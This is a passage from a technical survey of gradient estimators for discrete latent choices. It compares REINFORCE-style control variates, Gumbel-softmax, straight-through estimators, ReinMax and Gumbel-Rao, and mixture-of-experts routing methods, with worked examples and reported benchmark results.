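These gains are small, and comparing the methods by number of training steps favors REBAR and MuProp, which both need about twice as much computation per step as NVIL. RELAX improved training speed more than the final score. On the one-layer Omniglot model, it matched REBAR's best validation score after 566 passes through the data instead of 2,086. On the other three linear models, it needed 31% to 38% fewer passes.

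Better training scores did not always lead to better scores on new data. Tucker and colleagues also trained a nonlinear model to predict the bottom half of a digit from the top half. REBAR reached a training bound of −46.4, compared with −54.1 for NVIL, but the two methods scored about the same on test images, at −61.3 and −61.2. In the nonlinear autoencoders, RELAX had lower validation scores than REBAR, which Grathwohl and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

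### The dispute over action-dependent baselines

Reinforcement learning researchers had meanwhile tried similar ideas on simulated robots, using baselines that depend on the action as well as the state. Several groups reported large improvements. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) found that most of these improvements had other causes.

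They split the variance of the gradient estimate into three parts:

$$\text{variance}=\Sigma_s+\Sigma_a+\Sigma_\tau.$$

The first part of the variance comes from which states the agent visits, the second ($\Sigma_a$) from which action it samples there, and the third ($\Sigma_\tau$) from everything that happens afterwards. A baseline affects only $\Sigma_a$, and an ordinary state-dependent baseline already removes most of that. On a simple control problem, and on a simulated humanoid when the method used the full return, $\Sigma_\tau$ was much larger than what remained of $\Sigma_a$. Even a perfect action-dependent baseline would therefore have made little difference.

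Generalised advantage estimation, a common technique, reduces $\Sigma_\tau$ by replacing part of the sampled return with a learned prediction. With this technique, a perfect action-dependent baseline would have helped, but the learned ones were no better than learned state-dependent baselines.

To explain the earlier results, Tucker and colleagues examined the published code of three methods:

- **Q-Prop**, by Gu and colleagues (2017), rescaled the main gradient term but not the correction term, which made the estimate biased. With the same rescaling on both terms, Q-Prop did about as well as TRPO, a standard method with no action-dependent baseline. The biased version beat both on the two continuous tasks.
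- **Stein control variates**, by Hao Liu and colleagues (2018), appeared to cut the variance by up to six orders of magnitude. The comparison used a poorly fitted value function, and adding a state-dependent baseline reduced the variance by a similar amount. The code also fitted the baseline to the current batch before using it on that batch. A flexible enough network could then predict every reward exactly and leave nothing to learn from.
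- **LAX**, the version of RELAX for continuous actions, had two errors in its code for continuous control. After correcting them, Tucker and colleagues saw no improvement over a state-dependent baseline on the task they tested.

The code for Wu and colleagues' method was not yet available, so the review does not directly assess their results. None of the groups seems to have published a rebuttal. In their paper, Grathwohl and colleagues thank Tucker for finding a bug in their reinforcement learning code.

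The criticism does not extend to the autoencoder results. Tucker and colleagues limit their finding about LAX to continuous control, since the other experiments used separate code. They also expect action-dependent baselines to help where single actions strongly affect the outcome, as in an autoencoder with one layer of discrete units. Once the encoder picks a code, the decoder computes the reward without further randomness, so $\Sigma_\tau$ is zero. In a long program or chain of thought, many random choices follow the first one, so $\Sigma_\tau$ is likely to be large for the early steps.

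The review also suggests a simpler priority, fitting the ordinary baseline better. Robot benchmarks end after a fixed number of steps, but most value functions did not account for the steps remaining. Accounting for them improved learning more than making the baseline depend on the action did.

### Committing too early

Besides reducing variance, a baseline can keep the policy from reinforcing a worse option just because it was sampled. Suppose two options earn 1.0 and 0.9, and the policy picks each half the time. Without a baseline, sampling either option raises its logit because both rewards are positive, and the increase is almost as large for the worse option. A few unlucky samples at the start can make the worse option more likely, and sampling it more often then raises its logit further. With a baseline of 0.95, sampling the worse option lowers its logit.

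Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, show that gradient noise and the curvature of the objective are not enough to predict how such policies learn. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) analyzes the natural policy gradient, a variant that divides the update for a sampled option by that option's probability. The paper proves that without a baseline, the method has a nonzero probability of settling permanently on a worse option. With the policy's average reward as the baseline and a suitable learning rate, the method finds the best option with probability 1.

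The baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive, not by lowering the variance, which has no upper bound with or without it. With the baseline, no option's probability falls faster than about $1/t$ after $t$ updates, so the policy keeps sampling every option. The proof assumes access to the true average reward, which a real system has to estimate.

### Trust regions and weighted imitation

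A trust region restricts how far each update can move the policy's probabilities from their previous values. This prevents one bad gradient estimate from ruining the policy, though it doesn't make the estimates more accurate. PPO is a common approximate version.

DAPS, the method that Drolet and colleagues developed for discrete autoencoders, combines a trust region with a form of imitation. The encoder is the policy, and each update has five steps:

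1. For each image $x$, the encoder samples $K$ codes, and the decoder computes how well each code reconstructs the image. The reconstruction log-probability is the return $R^k$.
2. The method subtracts a baseline, the logarithm of the sum of $\exp(R^k)$ over the samples, to get an advantage $A^k$.
3. It defines a better encoder, $q^*$, as the distribution with the highest expected advantage plus $\beta$ times the entropy, within a limited Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current encoder $q_\theta$. The solution is

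$$q^*(z\mid x)\propto\exp\!\left(\frac{A(z,x)+\eta\log q_\theta(z\mid x)}{\eta+\beta}\right),$$

where a larger $\eta$ keeps $q^*$ closer to $q_\theta$.

4. Each sampled code gets a weight $w^k$ proportional to $q^*(z^k\mid x)/q_\theta(z^k\mid x)$, and the weights for an image add up to 1. The encoder then learns to imitate its own samples in proportion to these weights, by minimising $-\sum_k w^k\log q_\theta(z^k\mid x)$. The decoder trains by ordinary backpropagation on the same codes.
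5. The method adjusts $\eta$ to keep the effective sample size, $(\sum_k w^k)^2/\sum_k (w^k)^2$, near a target between $K/4$ and $3K/4$. This number is $K$ when all weights are equal and 1 when a single sample has all the weight.

The baseline in step 2 has no effect on the final weights, because any constant subtracted from all the returns cancels when the weights are scaled to add up to 1. The weights introduce some bias, which shrinks as $K$ grows.

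If two equally likely codes have log-probabilities of −540 and −546, and the target effective sample size is 1.5, then $\eta+\beta$ must be about 4.6, which gives the codes weights of 0.79 and 0.21. If the difference were 600 instead of 6, $\eta$ would rise until the weights were the same. The step size therefore adapts to the scale of the loss without manual tuning.

The same mechanism could amplify meaningless differences early in training, when the decoder has not yet learned to use the codes. The entropy setting $\beta$ limits this, because $\eta+\beta$ cannot fall below $\beta$. Drolet and colleagues got their best results by starting with a high $\beta$ and lowering it during training. They say this gives more exploration at first and more emphasis on reconstruction later.

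### DAPS on ImageNet

Drolet and colleagues compressed 256 by 256 ImageNet photographs into 1,024 tokens with 1,024 possible values each, or 1.28 kilobytes per image. They compared DAPS with Gumbel-softmax, Gumbel-Rao (a less noisy version of Gumbel-softmax) and two quantisation methods, VQ-VAE and FSQ. VQ-VAE replaces each encoder output with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, and FSQ rounds it to one of a few fixed levels.

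An autoregressive encoder picks tokens one at a time, each based on the earlier ones, while a parallel encoder picks them all at once. The table gives averages over five runs. PSNR measures how closely the reconstructed pixels match the originals (higher is better), and FID measures how much the reconstructions' overall statistics differ from those of real images (lower is better).

| Method | Encoder | PSNR | FID |
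|---|---|---|---|
| DAPS | Autoregressive | 24.66 | 48.65 |
| DAPS | Parallel | 24.40 | 57.43 |
| Gumbel-softmax | Parallel | 24.49 | 51.66 |
| Gumbel-Rao | Autoregressive | 23.01 | 73.21 |
| Gumbel-Rao | Parallel | 21.85 | 99.15 |
| FSQ | Quantisation | 24.24 | 54.54 |
| VQ-VAE | Quantisation | 23.83 | 65.01 |

Autoregressive DAPS did best on both measures, but with parallel encoders, Gumbel-softmax beat DAPS. Drolet and colleagues left autoregressive Gumbel-softmax out of this experiment because it was unstable at the standard learning rate. DAPS's advantage on ImageNet therefore seems to be that it can train an autoregressive encoder reliably. Unlike Gumbel-softmax, it doesn't have to backpropagate through the chain of 1,024 sampling steps.

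On CIFAR-10, DAPS beat Gumbel-softmax with either type of encoder. On MNIST, the quantisation methods had slightly higher PSNR. An autoencoder trained in the style of PPO did much worse than DAPS on both datasets, so a trust region alone does not explain the results. The experiments did not include REBAR or RELAX.

PPO-style training has worked better elsewhere, with extra safeguards. In *Latent Memory Palace*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies that produce a variable number of discrete tokens before each movement. The policies were rewarded for tokens that predicted a human demonstrator's action well and penalised for tokens that would be hard to predict from the robot's observations alone. The penalty has one term per token, so it gives faster feedback than a single score at the end. The policies did better than a strong diffusion-based method on all the real-robot tasks.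 However, Zhu and colleagues report that training is sensitive to its settings and that the token distribution tends to collapse without enough stored samples or regularisation.

### When every sample fails

All these methods learn from differences in reward between choices, so none of them solves the cold-start problem. As the four-step example showed, a baseline barely helps when nearly every sample fails.

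The more elaborate methods have the same limitation. RELAX fits its learned function only to zeros, so the function contains no information about which program would work. When returns are equal and samples are equally likely, DAPS weights every sample equally and trains the policy to make its own random samples more likely. Each of these updates moves the policy in a random direction, although they average to zero.

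REBAR can get some information from a failed sample if the reward is differentiable, because the slope at the relaxed choice may point towards a better one. But its gradient estimate still averages to the true gradient of the discrete objective, which is tiny during a cold start. Lin and Ie's analysis shows that reducing noise does not speed up the escape from a cold start. Using the relaxed slope without REBAR's correction does change the expected gradient, but it makes the estimate biased.

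## Continuous relaxations: Gumbel-softmax and straight-through estimators

REBAR backpropagates through a relaxed copy of the choice and then corrects the resulting gradient to make it unbiased. Several popular methods leave out the correction. Their gradients have some bias, but they need only one evaluation of the downstream network and are usually much less noisy.

### Sampling with Gumbel noise

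The first step is to separate the randomness from the policy's parameters. The Gumbel-max trick does this for a choice among $n$ options with probabilities $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$:

1. For each option, draw a uniform random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 and compute $g_i=-\log(-\log u_i)$, which has a Gumbel distribution.
2. Add $g_i$ to $\log\pi_i$ to get a score.
3. Pick the option with the highest score.

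This picks option $i$ with probability exactly $\pi_i$. The score equals $-\log(w_i/\pi_i)$, where $w_i=-\log u_i$ is a random waiting time with rate 1. Dividing by $\pi_i$ changes the rate to $\pi_i$, and the option with the shortest wait has the highest score. Option $i$ has the shortest wait with probability $\pi_i/\sum_j\pi_j=\pi_i$.

The noise no longer depends on the policy, and the scores change smoothly with its parameters. Only step 3 still blocks the gradient. Gumbel-softmax, which Jang and colleagues and Maddison and colleagues introduced in separate papers, replaces that step with a softmax at temperature $\tau$:

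$$s_i=\frac{\exp\big((\log\pi_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\log\pi_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

The result is a blend of all the options, with weights that add up to 1. The table follows one sample with three options.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Uniform draw | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Gumbel noise | −0.19 | 1.03 | 0.37 |
| Score | −0.88 | −0.17 | −1.24 |
| Hard choice | 0 | 1 | 0 |
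| Relaxed choice, $\tau=2$ | 0.307 | 0.437 | 0.256 |
| Relaxed choice, $\tau=0.1$ | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.000 |

At the low temperature, the relaxed choice is almost the same as the hard one, but most of the gradient comes from a few rare samples. The slope of B's weight with respect to B's logit is $s_B(1-s_B)/\tau$, which is 0.123 at $\tau=2$ but 0.009 at $\tau=0.1$. For most noise draws at a low temperature, the slope is close to zero, but when two scores nearly tie, it can reach $1/(4\tau)$, or 2.5 at $\tau=0.1$. For a yes-or-no choice, the mean square of the slope grows in proportion to $1/\tau$ as the temperature falls.

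Lowering the temperature therefore brings the relaxed problem closer to the original discrete one but makes the gradient noisier. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) shows the same trade-off between bias and variance in simulations with discrete random events.

### Soft training and hard use

A network trained on blends will usually have to work with hard choices later, and the two can give very different results. Take the loss $(b-0.45)^2$ from the discussion of REBAR, where $b$ is 0 or 1. At a temperature of 10, training on blends finds a logit of −2, which gives relaxed values close to 0.45 and an average loss of about 0.002, lower than any hard choice can achieve. With the same logit, a hard choice is 0 about 88% of the time and 1 otherwise, and its average loss is 0.214.

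Blends can also carry much more information than a single choice from a list. The policy can encode details of the input in the exact weights, and the downstream network can learn to decode them. Both fail when the weights become 0 or 1. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, trained two networks to communicate through relaxed symbols. Switching to discrete symbols at test time cut the networks' success rate by up to 20%. The receiving network was recurrent, so each discrete symbol also changed how it processed the later ones.

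The usual remedy is annealing: starting at a high temperature and lowering it during training. Early updates then have less noise, and the downstream network gradually adapts to nearly discrete choices. But the noise returns at the end, and the schedule also has to be tuned. The gradient becomes unreliable before the policy has learned much if the temperature falls too early, and the mismatch remains if it stays too high.

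### Straight-through gradients

A straight-through estimator avoids the mismatch by using the hard choice in the forward pass and a smooth substitute only in the backward pass. Write $D$ for the hard choice as a vector with a 1 for the sampled option and 0 elsewhere, and $f(D)$ for the loss. The basic version uses the policy's probabilities as the substitute:

$$\hat g_{\text{ST}}=\frac{\partial f(D)}{\partial D}\,\frac{d\pi}{d\theta}.$$

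Straight-through Gumbel-softmax uses the relaxed sample that belongs to the same noise:

$$\hat g_{\text{STGS}}=\frac{\partial f(D)}{\partial D}\,\frac{d\,\mathrm{softmax}\big((\log\pi+g)/\tau\big)}{d\theta}.$$

Either estimator takes one line of code. The downstream network receives $D+\pi-c$, where $c$ is a copy of $\pi$ that the software treats as a constant. This expression equals $D$, but its derivative is that of $\pi$. The Gumbel version uses the relaxed sample in place of $\pi$.

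The downstream network now receives only hard choices in training, as it will in use. However, the gradient is no longer that of any objective that training is known to minimise, whereas fully relaxed training follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the relaxed loss.

The two versions work best at different temperatures. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, tried nine temperatures from 0.1 to 5 on discrete autoencoders. Straight-through Gumbel-softmax worked best at 1 or below, where the relaxed sample is closer to the hard choice, while basic straight-through worked best at 1 or above. Lowering the temperature does not reduce the bias of basic straight-through as it does for the Gumbel-softmax version, and raising it makes the gradient smoother.

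### More information from each sample

REINFORCE uses one number from each sample, the loss, while backpropagation through the downstream network gives a derivative for every option, including those the policy did not pick. If the policy sampled option 3 of 10, these derivatives estimate how the loss would change if the input contained a little less of option 3 and a little more of option 7.

The difference grows with the number of choices. In the earlier example of 200 binary units, each of which adds 0 or 1 to the loss, REINFORCE with an average-loss baseline had 14 times as much noise as signal for each unit. With straight-through, the derivative of the loss with respect to each unit is 1, whatever the other 199 do. Every sample then gives the exact gradient, 0.25 per unit. (It is exact because this loss is linear.)

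Experiments on autoencoders also show a large gap between REINFORCE and relaxation. In *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator*, Paulus, Maddison and Krause (2020) trained models with binary latent variables on MNIST for 50,000 updates, after tuning each method separately. They measured the negative evidence lower bound on test images, where lower is better. With 20 images per batch, REINFORCE scored 202.6, straight-through Gumbel-softmax 100.7 and full relaxation 98.2. With 200 images per batch, the scores were 121.4, 97.1 and 96.4. REINFORCE had only a running average as its baseline, so these figures overstate the advantage of relaxation over REINFORCE with better control variates.

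More information does not make the expected gradient large, however. Write $d_k$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to option $k$. The straight-through gradient for that option's logit is

$$\pi_k\Big(d_k-\sum_j\pi_j d_j\Big).$$

This has the same form as the exact gradient, including the factor $\pi_k$, but with derivatives in place of losses. An option with a probability of 0.0001 still gets a tiny gradient unless its derivative is very large. A higher temperature in the backward pass helps somewhat. For two options with probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.9999, a temperature of 2 makes the factor for the rare option about 50 times larger.

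The derivatives are also a poor guide to which option is best while the downstream network is untrained, because that network has not yet learned how to use the options.

### A loss with the wrong resting point

Straight-through replaces the difference in loss between two options with a slope, and the slope can point the wrong way. Take the loss $(b-0.45)^2$ again, which is 0.2025 for 0 and 0.3025 for 1. If the policy picks 1 with probability $p$, the exact gradient with respect to the logit is

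$$p(1-p)\,\big(0.3025-0.2025\big)=0.1\,p(1-p).$$

It is always positive, so gradient descent lowers $p$ towards its best value, 0.

The slope of the loss is $2(b-0.45)$, which is 1.1 at $b=1$ and −0.9 at $b=0$. Straight-through multiplies the slope at the sampled value by $p(1-p)$. On average, this gives

$$p(1-p)\,\big(1.1\,p-0.9\,(1-p)\big)=2\,p(1-p)(p-0.45).$$

This is positive above $p=0.45$ and negative below it, so training settles at 0.45, where the average loss is 0.2475 instead of 0.2025. More samples or larger batches would not help, because the error is in the average.

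The expression is exactly the gradient of $(p-0.45)^2$, the loss the network would have if it received the probability $p$ itself as input, and this loss is lowest at $p=0.45$. For a quadratic loss, straight-through in effect optimises the average choice, even though the downstream network never receives that average.

### Averaging the slopes at both ends

Liu and colleagues designed ReinMax to reduce this bias. They begin with the exact gradient, with the expected loss as a baseline. Writing $e_i$ for the vector that represents option $i$,

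$$\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}[f(D)]=\sum_i\sum_j\pi_j\,\big[f(e_i)-f(e_j)\big]\,\nabla_\theta\pi_i.$$

Computing the bracket for every pair would require evaluating the loss for every option. They prove that straight-through has the same average as this formula with the bracket replaced by $f'(e_j)\cdot(e_i-e_j)$, a first-order approximation that assumes the slope stays the same from $e_j$ to $e_i$.

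Wang and Bui explain the improvement as a problem of measuring an area. Let $x$ run from 0 to 1 as the input moves in a straight line from $e_j$ to $e_i$, and let $h(x)$ be the loss along the way. Then

$$f(e_i)-f(e_j)=\int_0^1 h'(x)\,dx,$$

which is the area under the curve of the slope. Straight-through approximates it by a rectangle of height $h'(0)$. ReinMax uses a trapezoid with the correct height at each end:

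$$f(e_i)-f(e_j)\approx\tfrac12\big(h'(0)+h'(1)\big).$$

If the loss is quadratic, its slope changes at a constant rate along the line, so the top of the trapezoid matches the curve and the result is exact. In the example, the two slopes, −0.9 and 1.1, average to 0.1, which is the difference between 0.3025 and 0.2025.

One sample supplies the slope at only one end. ReinMax makes up for this by changing the weights. For a yes-or-no choice, straight-through multiplies the slope by $p(1-p)$ in either case, while ReinMax multiplies it by $(1-p)/2$ after sampling a 1 and by $p/2$ after sampling a 0. Averaging over the two outcomes gives

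$$p\cdot\frac{1-p}{2}\,f'(1)+(1-p)\cdot\frac p2\,f'(0)=p(1-p)\,\frac{f'(0)+f'(1)}{2},$$

as required. For any number of options, let $J(q)=\mathrm{diag}(q)-qq^\top$ be the derivative of a softmax whose output is $q$. The estimator is then

$$\hat g_{\text{ReinMax}}=\frac{\partial f(D)}{\partial D}\Big[2J\Big(\frac{\pi+D}{2}\Big)-\frac12J(\pi)\Big].$$

It needs one forward and one backward pass, like straight-through, and no second derivatives.

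The larger weight on rare choices makes ReinMax noisier. The table compares the methods on the example at $p=0.1$. A positive average means gradient descent moves $p$ in the right direction.

| Estimator | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0.009 | 0 |
| Straight-through | −0.063 | 0.054 |
| ReinMax | 0.009 | 0.162 |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 0.009 | 0.088 |
| REINFORCE, average loss as baseline | 0.009 | 0.024 |

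For a single binary choice, REINFORCE with a baseline is the best of these estimators. It would lose this advantage with hundreds of choices, because the other choices would add noise to the loss.

ReinMax is not exact for other losses. With an exponent of 3 instead of 2 in the example, ReinMax gives about twice the true gradient, and with 1.5 it gives about half, but the sign is right in both cases. In Liu and colleagues' tests with 128 such variables, ReinMax came close to the best possible loss for all three exponents, while basic straight-through did badly. A neural network's loss can curve much more sharply between two options, in which case ReinMax may get even the sign wrong.

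On autoencoders with 200 binary latent variables, ReinMax also did better than unbiased methods. Its negative training bound on MNIST was 97.8, compared with 102.0 for RELAX and 100.5 for RODEO, a later control-variate method by Shi and colleagues (2022). On Omniglot, the bounds were 107.5 for ReinMax, 115.7 for RELAX and 115.0 for RODEO. Liu and colleagues found that REINFORCE and RODEO did better on simpler problems, with fewer latent variables or larger batches.

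The gain was much smaller on ListOps. Five estimators reached between 66.3% and 68.1% test accuracy, with ReinMax the highest. Havrylov, Kruszewski and Joulin had suspected that biased gradients explained the poor results of Gumbel-softmax on this task. But a less biased gradient barely helped, so something else, such as co-adaptation, probably limited these models' accuracy.

### Averaging out the noise

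Paulus and colleagues' Gumbel-Rao estimator reduces the variance of these estimators. In the Gumbel-max trick, many different noise draws lead to the same hard choice. The downstream derivative depends only on that choice, but the Gumbel-softmax slope also depends on the noise, which adds variance for no benefit. Gumbel-Rao samples the hard choice first, draws $K$ sets of noise that would all have produced it, and averages the slopes. This lowers the variance without changing the expected gradient, and the downstream network still runs only once.

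Gumbel-Rao made low temperatures usable. On short ListOps expressions, straight-through Gumbel-softmax reached 65.8% accuracy at a temperature of 1 but only 38.8% at 0.01. Gumbel-Rao with 1,000 noise draws reached 67.0% at a temperature of 1 and 66.5% at 0.01, and ten draws gave most of the benefit. The improvement was largest with small batches, because a large batch already averages out much of the noise.

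Wang and Bui applied the same idea to ReinMax. After 50 passes of training on a small autoencoder, they measured a standard deviation of 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for straight-through. They traced the difference to the first term of the ReinMax formula, where the softmax derivative itself depends on the sampled choice. Their two estimators change that term:

- **ReinMax-Rao** replaces it with a Gumbel-Rao estimate at the same point. This reduces the variance but adds bias.
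- **ReinMax-CV** keeps the original term and subtracts a control variate, a straight-through Gumbel-softmax gradient, then adds back a Gumbel-Rao estimate of its average.

The autoencoder had four latent variables with eight options each, so Wang and Bui could compute the exact gradient from all 4,096 codes. They measured bias by the angle between the exact gradient and the average of 1,024 estimates. Of the three ReinMax estimators, ReinMax had the smallest bias and the highest variance, ReinMax-Rao had the largest bias and the lowest variance, and ReinMax-CV was in between. Even ReinMax-Rao was less biased than the older estimators. In theory, ReinMax-CV should have the same bias as ReinMax, but its bias was larger, probably because the common implementation of Gumbel-Rao ignores part of the derivative.

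The table gives the negative bound on MNIST test images after 160 passes through the data (lower is better). "ST" is basic straight-through and "STGS" is straight-through Gumbel-softmax.

| Latent variables | ST | STGS | Gumbel-Rao | ReinMax | ReinMax-Rao | ReinMax-CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 with 8 options | 137.0 | 128.7 | 127.6 | 127.3 | 126.6 | 126.6 |
| 24 with 4 options | 113.6 | 103.8 | 102.9 | 102.3 | 103.3 | 102.5 |
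| 16 with 8 options | 114.8 | 101.4 | 102.1 | 100.7 | 100.7 | 100.2 |
| 12 with 16 options | 114.5 | 102.7 | 111.3 | 100.9 | 100.3 | 100.6 |
| 8 with 64 options | 115.5 | 106.0 | 113.7 | 103.4 | 102.8 | 103.0 |
| 30 with 10 options | 136.5 | 101.7 | 104.0 | 100.8 | 101.0 | 100.5 |

The new estimators improve on ReinMax by at most 0.7 and take about three times as long to compute. ReinMax-Rao did best in the two settings with the most options per variable, which suggests that low variance matters more there. The straight-through score in the last row looks anomalous, because Wang and Bui's training score in that setting was 136.7, while Liu and colleagues got 112.6.

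Reducing the bias further looks difficult. Wang and Bui tried unequal weights for the two slopes, but equal weights worked best. Simpson's rule, a more accurate way to measure an area, would need the slope halfway between two options, where the input is not a valid choice. Fitting a cubic curve would need second derivatives, which take too much computation for large networks.

### Where there is no slope to follow

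All these estimators need the derivative of the loss with respect to the choice. A table interpreter or a human judge doesn't provide one, so if the reward comes from either, training has to use REINFORCE or fit a differentiable substitute for the interpreter or judge and accept its errors.

Full relaxation also needs a downstream network that accepts blends of the discrete options. A parser cannot half-merge two phrases, because everything it does next depends on which items remain. Paulus and colleagues therefore left full relaxation out of their ListOps experiment. Straight-through still works in such cases if the loss has a derivative at the hard choice.

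In other networks, blending is possible but wastes computation. A layer with 64 alternative subnetworks saves computation by running only a few of them, and blending their outputs would require running all 64. ReinMax would too, because it needs a derivative for every option. Liu and colleagues mention a variant, SparseMixer, that needs only part of the network because it compares the chosen subnetwork with an output of zero.

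Long chains of dependent choices can also make gradients vanish or explode. If a policy picks 1,000 tokens in a row, the gradient for the first one has to pass back through all the later steps. If each step shrinks it by 1%, only 0.004% of it arrives, and if each step enlarges it by 1%, it grows about 21,000-fold. Each hard choice along the way also adds bias. Drolet and colleagues found Gumbel-softmax unstable and DAPS reliable in this setting. REINFORCE never backpropagates from one sampled choice to an earlier one, but its gradient estimates get noisier as the chain gets longer.

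### Communication games

Havrylov and Titov compared straight-through Gumbel-softmax with REINFORCE on a game for two networks. The sender takes a photograph as input and produces a message of up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000. The receiver uses the message to pick out the photograph from a set of 128. The sender is the policy, the message is the discrete latent variable, and the receiver is the downstream network. Neither network starts with any language, so they have to learn a code during training.

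REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates to converge as the straight-through method, and it ended with a lower success rate for messages of more than one symbol. It did worse even though Havrylov and Titov gave it a moving-average baseline, scaled its updates by the spread of recent rewards and searched for its best learning rate, while the straight-through method used a default one. Learning a baseline for each image did not significantly improve its results.

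Longer messages made straight-through training faster, even though the number of possible messages grows exponentially with length. With REINFORCE, there was no clear relation between length and speed. Straight-through training possibly sped up because each symbol gets its own derivative, so a longer message gives the sender more ways to improve.

When messages were only one symbol long, REINFORCE performed best. Havrylov and Titov suggest that an unbiased gradient matters more than a low-noise one in this easier setting. That agrees with the pattern in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

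They also checked whether the biased gradient pointed in a useful direction. After the first 400 updates, it was within 90 degrees of the true gradient more than 99% of the time. When the angle is below 90 degrees, a small enough descent step still reduces the loss. We can infer little from this about the first 400 updates, when the receiver was least trained.

### Choosing experts in large networks

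The largest comparisons come from mixture-of-experts models. Some layers of these models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a small network called a router picks one or a few of them for each token. The router is the policy, and the experts and the rest of the model are the downstream network, which usually trains at the same time as the router.

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 language models of six base sizes with up to 512 experts per layer. They compared three ways to route:

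- **REINFORCE** with a learned baseline rewards the router when the model predicts the next token well.
- **S-BASE** multiplies the chosen expert's output by the router's probability for that expert, which lets a gradient reach the router. It also spreads the tokens evenly over the experts.
- **Hashing** assigns each token to an expert by a fixed rule, with nothing to learn.

S-BASE had the lowest loss at every size, followed by REINFORCE and then hashing. REINFORCE was close to S-BASE in small models but fell behind in larger ones. Clark and colleagues fitted curves to the results to estimate the base size at which adding experts would stop helping. The estimates were 937 billion parameters for S-BASE, 85 billion for REINFORCE and 83 billion for hashing. At around 85 billion parameters, a router trained with REINFORCE would be hardly better than a fixed rule. These estimates are extrapolations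 and depend on the amount of training data, which was 130 billion tokens for every model.

S-BASE does not relax the choice of expert as Gumbel-softmax does. Its gradient indicates how strongly to weight the expert that the router picked, not whether a different expert would have been better. Its balancing step may also explain part of its lead. The comparison therefore shows that REINFORCE can perform worse than a simple biased gradient at scale, but it does not show that relaxation is the reason.

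*Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing* (Muqeeth, Liu and Raffel, 2023) compared REINFORCE with straight-through Gumbel-softmax, using a temperature that fell during training for the latter. It also tested two other learned methods and a hand-written rule that sends each kind of example to its own expert. The learned routers often did worse than the rule, although they could in principle have found a better routing.

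Their alternative, SMEAR, averages the *parameters* of the experts with the router's probabilities as weights and runs the single merged expert. Ordinary backpropagation then gives the exact gradient. The model also uses merged experts after training, so there is no mismatch between soft training and hard use. With 8 experts and 128 tokens, merging adds about 3% to the arithmetic of running one expert, whereas running all eight would multiply it by eight. This advantage disappears if each token needs its own mixture, so SMEAR suits models that route a whole input at once. SMEAR outperformed both the learned routers and the hand-written rule.

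More recently, Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2026) improved the straight-through approach in *ProbMoE*. They sample a set of exactly $k$ experts and compute each expert's probability of being in the set. The forward pass uses the sampled set, and the backward pass uses those probabilities in its place. They fine-tuned OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE and compared the method with three others: a frozen router; conventional training, in which the router gets a gradient only through the weights of the chosen experts; and DenseMixer, which uses a straight-through gradient and runs every expert during training. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics problems and a language model's ratings of translations.

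| Model and task | Frozen router | Conventional | DenseMixer | ProbMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, mathematics | 44.9 | 45.9 | 47.0 | 50.2 |
| OLMoE, translation | 28.3 | 27.6 | 30.3 | 31.6 |
| Qwen, mathematics | 53.4 | 53.3 | 55.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen, translation | 32.8 | 30.0 | 33.8 | 39.2 |

Conventional training did no better than leaving the router alone in three of the four rows. DenseMixer improved on conventional training in all four. ProbMoE was the best in three, but was no better than conventional training on mathematics with Qwen.

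The forward and backward passes also had to match. When ProbMoE sampled the experts but used DenseMixer's kind of gradient, its average accuracy on mathematics with OLMoE fell from 50.2% to 46.6%. Two other methods did poorly on Qwen. ReMoE, which makes the routing fully continuous, scored 46.3 on mathematics and 17.0 on translation, and SparseMixer scored below 4 on both. Fine-tuning may be an unfair test of these two methods, which were designed for training from scratch. Zhao and colleagues did not test REINFORCE.

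REINFORCE remains the natural choice when the reward comes from outside the network. In *Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a router picks an expert at each step of a task in an interactive environment and learns by REINFORCE. A straight-through estimator is used only for a penalty on switching experts too often. Replacing that estimator with Gumbel-softmax made no real difference to the success rate, which went from 93.8% to 93.6%.

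The two kinds of gradient can also work together. Gong, Sun and Li (2026), in *Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients*, start from the expected loss over random sets of $k$ items, which can be experts or documents for a language model to read. The selector's parameters affect this loss in two ways, by changing which set it samples and by changing how much weight each item in the set gets. The exact gradient for one sampled set $I$ therefore has two terms:

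$$(\ell-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(I\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\ell,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $b$ is a baseline, the average loss on the other examples in the batch. The first term is REINFORCE, which trains the selector to pick better sets. The second is ordinary backpropagation, which adjusts the weights of items already in the set. Conventional routers use only the second term, so they get no direct signal about the items they left out.

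Gong and colleagues multiply the first term by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The gradient is biased but has little noise when $\lambda$ is 0, and is unbiased but noisy when $\lambda$ is 1. On an artificial regression problem, the combination was over 20% more accurate at picking the best item than methods that drop the REINFORCE term or approximate it. They also report lower prediction error than existing methods when training mixture-of-experts language models from scratch. The best value of $\lambda$ was strictly between 0 and 1.

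## Imitation pretraining from demonstrations and from search

In imitation pretraining, the policy first learns to copy examples of good choices, and reinforcement learning begins once the policy sometimes succeeds by itself. This avoids two problems with relaxation, which needs informative gradients from the downstream network and, even with them, gives very unlikely choices very small gradients.

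### Learning from example choices

The procedure has three steps:

1. Collect inputs $x$ together with good choices $z^*$. These can come from people, from hand-written rules, from a search, or from a relaxed neural model that has learned the task without any labelled choices.
2. Train the policy to give those choices a high probability, by minimising the cross-entropy loss

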